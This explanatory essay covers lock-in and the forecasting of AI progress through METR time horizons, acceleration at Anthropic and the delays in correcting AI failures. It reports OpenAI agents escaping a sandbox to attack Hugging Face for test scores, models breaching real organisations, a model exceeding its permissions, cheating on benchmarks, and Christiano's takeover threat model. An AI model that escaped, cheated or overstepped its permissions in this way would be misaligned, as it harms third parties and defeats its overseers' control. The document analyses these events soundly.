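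A short head start may matter less than this suggests. A rival probe that left a year later at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would overtake the first after about 110 light years, and our galaxy alone is about 100,000 light years across. An early launch would therefore decide who owns distant stars only if the first mover could also stop its rivals from launching, or kept sending faster probes itself. In another paper in Forethought's catalogue, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse consider whether a first mover could shut others out of space by occupying the best orbits and lunar sites, or by shooting down rockets at launch. They estimate about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it gives a decisive strategic advantage.

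The status of digital minds is harder because nobody knows what a correct decision would be. People may create vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing on whether any are conscious. Companies will want some to seem human, because customers like companions that appear to have feelings. Companies will also have reasons to train AI to prefer serving people or to deny being sentient. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which are bred for rapid growth and have no say in how they live.

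Giving AI systems too few rights or too many could be hard to undo. If society wrongly denied AI any protection, much of the economy might come to depend on its unpaid work, and an AI trained not to complain would give no sign that anything was wrong. If society gave every copy of an AI a vote, 1,000 copies that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity within two years and could block any attempt to take the vote back. More modest rights, such as owning property and making contracts, might make AI systems less inclined to seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly. But these rights would also give a hostile AI more resources to start with.

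### How a choice could last for millions of years

Each of these choices would settle the long-run future only if something preserved its effects. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would have to remember its values, stay committed to them and survive. They make no claim about how likely people are to build one.

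Remembering is the easiest part. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. An institution could store an entire AI mind and question it about new cases. Extra copies would protect it against damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies far enough apart that no single disaster could reach them all.

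Commitment is less certain, because an AI that keeps learning may change its values. For an important decision, the institution could start up several unchanged copies of the original AI, describe the situation to each in a different way, and let them vote. Voting would cancel random changes, but it wouldn't help if the same new argument persuaded every copy. A sufficiently conservative institution could keep the copies from hearing such arguments, and might even stop all progress in philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they can't rule out every source of change.

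On survival, they assume an institution that already dominates the world, so it could watch any possible rivals and keep them from building competing armies or leaving for space. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten people. They could endanger the whole planet mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the Sun for a few years, and machines could run on other sources of energy. The main threat it might not survive is contact with a stronger alien civilisation. Leaving that aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

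Forethought's later essay on persistence describes more ways people could preserve their own values. Stalin died in 1953, but a ruler with advanced technology might live indefinitely, or fill the police and the army with copies of himself. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation. A dictator who could do that would hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably until the wheel slows down and the ball settles. He expects history to settle in a similar way as people run out of major technologies to discover, leaders stop dying and rivals can no longer conquer one another.

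### Why lock-in might fail

Past attempts at permanent rule give plenty of reason to doubt that it is possible. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that such regimes fell to foreign enemies, internal revolts, new technologies or the deaths of their leaders, and that AGI could remove each of these causes. The evidence is mixed on how much leaders' deaths matter. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Longer lives alone would therefore do little to preserve most dictatorships, and the case for lasting rule depends much more on loyal AI and the absence of rivals.

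However, several great powers may well survive the transition. Each would then have to keep adapting to the others, and one that banned new ideas to protect its values could fall behind. Treaties enforced by AI systems on both sides could remove this pressure, and so could weapons that favour defence so strongly that borders never move. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but attackers eventually overcame it. A permanent stalemate would require that attackers never do so again, which is more plausible for star systems light years apart than for countries on one planet.

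A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, which discusses these ideas, objected that the power to redesign oneself and one's successors should make society less stable, because people who could rewrite their values might do so repeatedly. MacAskill's essay points out that some choices make their own reversal less likely. A believer, for example, might decide to obey a religious teacher and also to keep wanting to obey. The technology could make society more or less stable, depending on what people first used it for.

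Even supporters of the wider claim about this century find lock-in hard to defend. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky describes his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if society has a fixed chance of entering a lasting state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. But this gives little indication of when. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the probability is 63 per cent over a thousand years but less than 10 per cent over one century. The case for lock-in this century therefore depends on something raising the annual chance soon, most likely the rapid progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict. MacAskill has put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three.

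### What can wait for better advice

One argument for concentrating on alignment is that superintelligent advisers, if people will soon have them, could handle everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching for new drugs now if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or ways of reshaping people's preferences, because these will probably arrive late enough for AI to help.

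Settling other stars can also wait, but only if governments agree to delay it before anyone is ready to launch. They could temporarily ban sending probes beyond the solar system and use the time to work out a fair way to divide what is there. Rules for mining asteroids are more urgent because they could set a precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years.

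Countries would need to agree to share power before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Before the race, a country with a 20 per cent chance of winning might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once it has won, it loses that reason to share. Even before the race, the deal appeals only to governments that value the first fifth of those resources more than the last. It would also have to be enforced. AI might eventually verify that both sides were keeping their promises, but that technology could arrive after the race is over, so a promise made now might be worthless once one country has won.

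Good answers about whether digital minds are conscious may well require better science than people have, but companies already have to choose how their AI talks about its own feelings. Such choices can persist after the reasons for them no longer apply. James Tillman argues in Forethought's catalogue that training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations could carry rules written for current models over to much more capable ones. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, a law on AI welfare that expired after five years would force legislators to revisit the question.

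An expiry date works only while somebody can enforce it. A ruler with a loyal AI army could ignore both the date and any treaty on space. Preventing that concentration of power is more urgent than finding the right policy on asteroids or AI welfare, because a society where power stays divided can still correct its other mistakes.

Politicians and officials must also be willing to take good advice and able to get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians often choose advisers for loyalty rather than competence, and might prefer an AI that flatters them. In 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. A six-month wait for permission is a minor problem at the ordinary pace of change, but if change were ten times faster, it would put officials the equivalent of five years behind.

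## How fast AI is advancing and how fast errors are corrected

By late 2026 researchers had several measures of how fast AI was advancing, with results ranging from steady progress to a recent doubling of pace. Enough serious AI failures had also occurred to compare that pace with how quickly people responded.

### Task lengths and doubling times

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out how long each task would take a human expert. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. An agent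 that succeeds at a two-hour task typically does it several times faster than a person.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold in a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold.

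These figures suggest that progress sped up, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. The new tasks also gave different estimates for the same models. The estimate for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

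The estimates are weakest for long tasks, which matter most to people worried about the latest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Later models exceeded what the test could reliably measure, and since May 2026 METR has warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of latest results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

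Cheating makes the results harder still to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test or used methods the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

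Even a perfect measurement of AI's time horizon on METR's tasks would leave out much of real work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human completion times are also closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project well. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

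### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen much more evenly. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch puts the growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, which tracks the index internally, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster.

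Individual results can look much more abrupt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. In two months, a horizon that doubles every 131 days should grow by about 40 per cent, and one that doubles every 89 days by about 60 per cent. The jump was larger than either trend predicts, but the error bars are so wide that it could be partly chance.

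Mathematics changed more suddenly. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in October 2026 AI produced a surge of new results, which Christiano thinks surpassed the progress of the previous decade. An index that averages many subjects may barely show a jump in one of them, so a year that felt abrupt to mathematicians can look smooth in the average.

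The right measure of AI progress depends on the danger. Average ability across tasks would be a reasonable guide if AI could gain a decisive advantage only by being good at nearly everything. But an intelligence explosion requires AI to be good at AI research in particular, and that ability could jump while the average rose steadily.

### Does AI already speed up its own development?

In the spring of 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could tell whether progress was accelerating. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and the more powerful Mythos came two months later. He thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to say. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share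 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

METR came to a different view two months later. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers worked at Anthropic with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

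Most of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models make a considerable difference. The technical report for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. Someone who saw only public models could reasonably describe Mythos as a single step up with no change in the trend, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

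METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by expanding its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that to 2 times. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, listed in its *Featured Research*, had found a median of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR thought even that might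 be too high. But the two figures needn't conflict. If AI did half of a company's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the company would move only twice as fast.

There are several reasons to doubt the estimate of twofold acceleration. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on tasks that are harder to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models. But METR's figure could be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research.

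Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that details of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying on the judgement of a small team whose members, by their own account, disagreed about what the evidence meant.

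A single measured doubling in the pace of AI progress is compatible with either steady progress or an intelligence explosion. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make four years' worth of old-rate progress in the next two years, which is fast but steady. If instead the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of old-rate progress, the next two years' worth will take one year, the following two years' worth will take six months, and the one after that will take three months. In theory, progress would then become unlimited within two years.

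How fast AI advances depends on what might limit it. METR saw no evidence of serious limits on ideas, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more information. METR also heard that AI was still helping Anthropic's researchers far more than it was replacing them. McCandlish agreed that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

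### Results from ordinary work

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Test designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they leave out the messier parts of real work. Naam prefers the records that OpenAI and Google now publish of how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

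According to OpenAI's records, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. METR had estimated in February that Opus 4.6 could do half of METR's 12-hour tasks. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that real work is considerably harder than METR's tasks.

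But the same records show rapid improvement. In March the agents had completed only 23 per cent of the shorter tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The records understate progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid the tasks that AI fails at.

Progress is also uneven within AI research. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29 per cent at building the environments in which models are trained and tested. People who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that the key ideas had come mostly from humans. Some thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, though one wasn't at all sure how long that would last. The last few tasks that need humans could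 delay an explosion for a long time, or it could begin soon after AI learned to do them.

Epoch found a similar gap in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index, the best index available. This is good evidence that AI will not soon replace most office workers. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where companies concentrate their efforts and can choose tasks that suit their models.

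### How long people took to respond

There is less data on how fast errors are corrected, because companies seldom publish when they fixed a problem. Four cases from 2026 have at least some dates.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking ability and looked for information that would raise their test scores. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

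Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In another case, a Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September.

The fourth case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved it.

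| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and on 18 August announced a two-week pause in some training |
| **Australian Medicare portal** | 18 June | By 10 September | Government notified on 10 September | Notification, which is not itself a repair |
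| **Anthropic's tests** | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | By 31 August, Anthropic had halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Internal tests before a planned October release | Before release | Press reports on 28 September | OpenAI cancelled the release |

The last case went best, because OpenAI found the fault before customers could use the model. On 17 November it launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports higher scores and lower prices than GPT-6 Astra's. These improvements don't establish that OpenAI repaired the fault that stopped GPT-6.1.

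Warnings can also arrive late. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, and it published a report on these risks in August. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which described the models of 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. It also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

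### Delays measured in doublings

A delay of 84 days means little by itself. One way to judge it is to ask how far AI advanced in the meantime:

doublings elapsed = correction lag ÷ doubling time

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the notification. That is about 0.7 of a doubling if the task horizon of the best models doubles every four months, which is close to METR's trend since 2023, and about 0.9 if it doubles every 89 days. If the trend held, the task horizon grew by roughly 60 to 90 per cent in that time.

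| Interval | Days | In four-month doublings | In 89-day doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack to the start of containment | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face attack to the announcement of the pause | 38 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Medicare access to notification | 84 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| First breach in Anthropic's tests to disclosure | 91–120 | 0.7–1.0 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Anthropic's July models to METR's public review | 113 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

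A full correction lag ends only when somebody makes an effective repair, and none of these intervals is measured to that point. The Medicare interval ends when the government learned of the problem, and fixing it might have taken much longer. The true ratios are therefore probably higher, unless the companies made repairs before they disclosed anything. The table also omits undiscovered failures, whose lags are still growing.

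People can be in danger even when the ratio is low. Nine days was quick enough at Hugging Face because the agents were after test scores, but it could be far too long if an AI were trying to seize power. A high ratio can be harmless if the failure does little damage and the repair works equally well on newer models. The ratio also uses METR's task horizon as a proxy for AI's general power. When a model's horizon doubles, the danger it poses may not double, though it could much more than double if the model gained one crucial ability.

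People can lower the ratio by responding to errors faster or by slowing AI. With a four-month doubling, notifying the government in 42 days instead of 84 would halve the Medicare figure, and so would slowing AI until it took eight months to double. Amodei proposed the second approach in September, writing that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used the time for alignment.

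In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace is for October, the following month. A few weeks may be too short to judge the proposal, but companies had clearly not yet gained much time.

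### Christiano's warning

Christiano once expected years of visible economic change before the most extreme AI arrived, but in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he warned that this period might be much shorter. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In the text he and Wiblin published, he says the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years and meaningful within six to 12 months. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as if they were fighting the American army.

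Christiano calls any probability he gives for an AI takeover subjective, since nobody has a good model of such an event or a set of similar cases to compare it with. His arguments are more useful than the number, and the first lecture covers why AI might try to take over. Training rewards models for high scores, and some learn to get them by cheating, lying or manipulating people. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the available remedies are promising but partial, and that developers can't yet rely on any of them.

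He treats the Hugging Face attack as a small version of the takeover he fears. He thinks it followed almost the same course, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those differences matter a great deal, because an AI that breaks into a company to improve its test score could stop once it has the score, whereas one that wanted control would have a reason to resist every attempt at repair. But the attack shows that agents can break out of a test and cause serious trouble without wanting control.

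The second lecture is about how soon AI could succeed. Christiano calls October's surge in mathematics an alarming warning shot, and asks what would happen if AI did the same for machine learning. He grants that machine learning is messier and that a shortage of computing power could slow it more. A mathematician can often test an idea by thinking, but a machine learning researcher may have to train a model and wait for the result. However, companies are putting much more money and effort into automating AI research than anyone ever put into automating mathematics. Christiano also sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years.

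He would therefore slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions needed to stop later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him on why stopping later would be harder. If a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods for building it would leak. Companies and regulators might also fail to notice a problem until it was too late. The harm from acting late could then far outweigh the few months it appeared to save.

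Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in November. The AI Futures Project now expects an AI that can do all AI research better than people in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had previously given a median date of around 2030. The group's members put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Lifland says he is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months.

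METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. These forecasts add little evidence for a short window because they depend heavily on the same partly redacted data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting. The forecasts are also easier to test than most claims about the long-run future. If 2027 ends without an AI that can do all of AI research, and companies haven't slowed down, the case for an imminent window will be weaker.

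### One record, four readings

Someone who expects a decisive window would see the early stages of one in this record. AI is speeding up AI research, and the people with the best access to Anthropic's data found nothing that would clearly stop it. Response times of weeks or months may be adequate now but would not be if research became several times faster. This reading assumes that the acceleration will continue, and the evidence so far is about a year of data from one company.

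Those who see the transition as a series of correctable steps can point out that people still direct the research. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that AI will remain a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On this view, a doubling of pace isn't yet such a break if people are still in charge. OpenAI has also made real corrections. It withheld a model that failed its tests, and it contained its agents within days of tracing the attack to them, although they had already broken into another company.

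People who fear a gradual loss of control would look at dependence on AI, which doesn't count as a failure. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to check other AI. Nobody could date the point at which such dependence became too great, so the ratio of lag to doubling time would never reflect it.

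The view that a few years will bring many separate decisions fits the autumn of 2026 quite well. Within about three months, Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see, OpenAI decided not to release a model, and several companies endorsed a slowdown that the American president opposed. Most of these choices are still reversible. For example, Congress could demand the full METR report, as Mowshowitz recommends. He also warns against relying on one date. He thinks a good plan must not need more time than 2027 allows, and must still work if the crucial events come later.

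## Whether this century is likely to be the most important one

Fast progress in AI may mean that something momentous is near, but whether this is the hinge of history also depends on how the present compares with all future times. Humanity could last another billion years, and nobody has data on any of them. MacAskill therefore asks how likely the claim is before considering any evidence. He thinks this prior probability is too low for any argument offered so far to overcome.

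### A very low starting point

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence for it. MacAskill sets his using the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so someone who knows only that they live there should give themselves a one in 54,000 chance of being among its 100 funniest people.

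He applies the same rule to being among the million most influential people ever. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With only a billion people per century, a tenth of the present level, ten thousand trillion people would live here in that time. If humanity also settled one in every thousand stars in the Milky Way, the total would reach a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the top million would then be one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is still one in 100 million.

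Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The usual measure of its strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The hinge claim would therefore need evidence as strong as three and a half independent decisive results combined. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics have examined in depth, could be that strong.

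But people do sometimes get evidence this strong. Anyone who watches a dealer lay out a shuffled pack of cards will believe the order they see, although its prior probability was one in 10<sup>68</sup>. MacAskill also calls the hinge claim "fishy". If the cards came out in perfect order, the observer should suspect that nobody had shuffled them, because that would explain the result much better than luck. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

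People could overestimate the importance of this century for several reasons. The present is more vivid than the past or the future, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to overrate the danger. MacAskill cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

MacAskill's earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quantifies this suspicion. Suppose people living at the most influential time would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, and people at any other time would have a 1 per cent chance of having such evidence. The Bayes factor is then 100, which would raise the post's prior for this century from one in 100,000 to only one in 1,000. He thinks 1 per cent is a low estimate, because the Reformation, the industrial revolution and both world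 wars could all have looked decisive at the time.

This is a better argument than the comparison with clinical trials, but it depends on which false alarms are relevant. People during the Reformation had good reason to expect lasting religious change, but they had no machine that could help design its successor. The more specific the evidence is, the fewer earlier periods could have produced it as a false alarm, and the higher the Bayes factor can be.

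The post also considers a stranger explanation, that we might be living in a simulation. If people in the far future simulate their history, they will probably simulate its most influential period more often than others, so anyone who seems to live in that period should give more weight to being in a simulation. MacAskill is reluctant to take this reasoning far and thinks it more likely that some of the arguments are just weak.

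### One spike, located now

MacAskill finds the lock-in view especially hard to believe because it concentrates influence in a few decades or a century. Nobody before the decisive window that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe had a comparable chance to shape the outcome, and nobody afterwards can change it. A graph of influence over time would be nearly flat except for one spike. If the graph covered a billion years and were 100 metres long, a century would take up a hundredth of a millimetre.

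He calls it "an astonishing claim" that almost everything of importance happens at essentially a single point, and that the point is now. In an online exchange with Ord, he added that almost nobody else had noticed. That is less true now that the heads of several AI companies say similar things in public.

MacAskill grants that the graph is an approximation. People who lived before the spike could still matter a great deal if they prevented extinction or shaped the values of the people alive during it. He is also less sure that the time of perils view implies such a spike.

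A spike in influence at some point in history would be much less surprising than a spike now. If permanent lock-in is possible, the first case of it would end most later chances to change course, so influence would naturally be concentrated before then. Two of MacAskill's critics argue that he has exaggerated how surprising it would be for the spike to come now.

### Averaging over possible futures

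The very low prior depends on the assumption that humanity has a vast future. Mogensen replies that people who believe in a time of perils are unsure whether humanity has such a future, and that accounting for their doubt changes the calculation.

Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If N were known to be n, the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/n. Since nobody knows N, the right prior is an average over its possible values:

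Pr(among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

When the size of a population, N, is uncertain, a member's prior chance of being its most influential is the average of 1/N across the possible sizes. Dividing 1 by the expected population, which gives 1/E(N), can be badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a group will have 10 members or 1,000. The average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 5 per cent. The expected size is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2 per cent, which is too low by a factor of about 25. The gap is so large because the expected size depends mostly on the 1,000-member case, while nearly all of the 5 per cent comes from the 10-member case.

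Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, which contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to the prior. Other possible futures can only add to this, so the prior is at least ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

The correction is mathematically right, but it supports the hinge claim less than its size suggests. Raising the probability from one in 77,000 to one in ten still requires a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Nearly all of the increase from the correction also comes from futures in which humanity dies out, where people today rank high partly because so few people come after them.

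In a March 2020 correction to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill accepts that the prior depends on how long civilisation lasts. He wants to assess the joint claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future follows it. People who believe in a time of perils usually want to prevent extinction because they think such a future is quite likely if humanity acts wisely, so they have to give the joint claim a substantial probability even though its prior is still tiny. Mogensen can fairly answer that the joint claim isn't what Parfit meant by the hinge of history, but Parfit's followers still need to answer this objection.

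### Ord's prior

Ord disputed the prior itself in a comment on the post. He thinks it is usually a mistake to pick an end point for the future and treat every century before it as equally likely. He argues that the probability should be lower for later centuries, especially for events such as extinction and lock-in, which can happen only once.

To illustrate, he uses Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If an event has not occurred in n periods, and its rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that it occurs in the next is 1/(n + 2). Ord prefers a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next one is about one in 2,000 under the first rule and one in 4,000 under the second.

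Ord then measures history in lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history. That raises the chance that this century is the most important one to about 5 or 2.5 per cent, and ordinary evidence could easily push it above 10 per cent.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach one in ten |
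|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | About 10<sup>17</sup> |
| We are among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | About 10 million |
| This is the most influential century (MacAskill's 2019 prior) | 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 |
| We are among the million most influential, with a 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | At least 1 in 77,000 | At most about 8,600 |
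| A pivotal event happens this century (Ord, counting years) | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000 | About 220 to 440 |
| A pivotal event happens this century (Ord, counting lives) | 2.5 to 5 per cent | About 2 to 4 |

MacAskill calls Ord's proposal "a red herring". One objection is that the answer depends on when the count begins. Counting from the first mammals gives a very different figure from counting from the first cities. Another is that the rule goes wrong for other superlatives. The first person to live would have to give themselves a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, the rule would give them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential.

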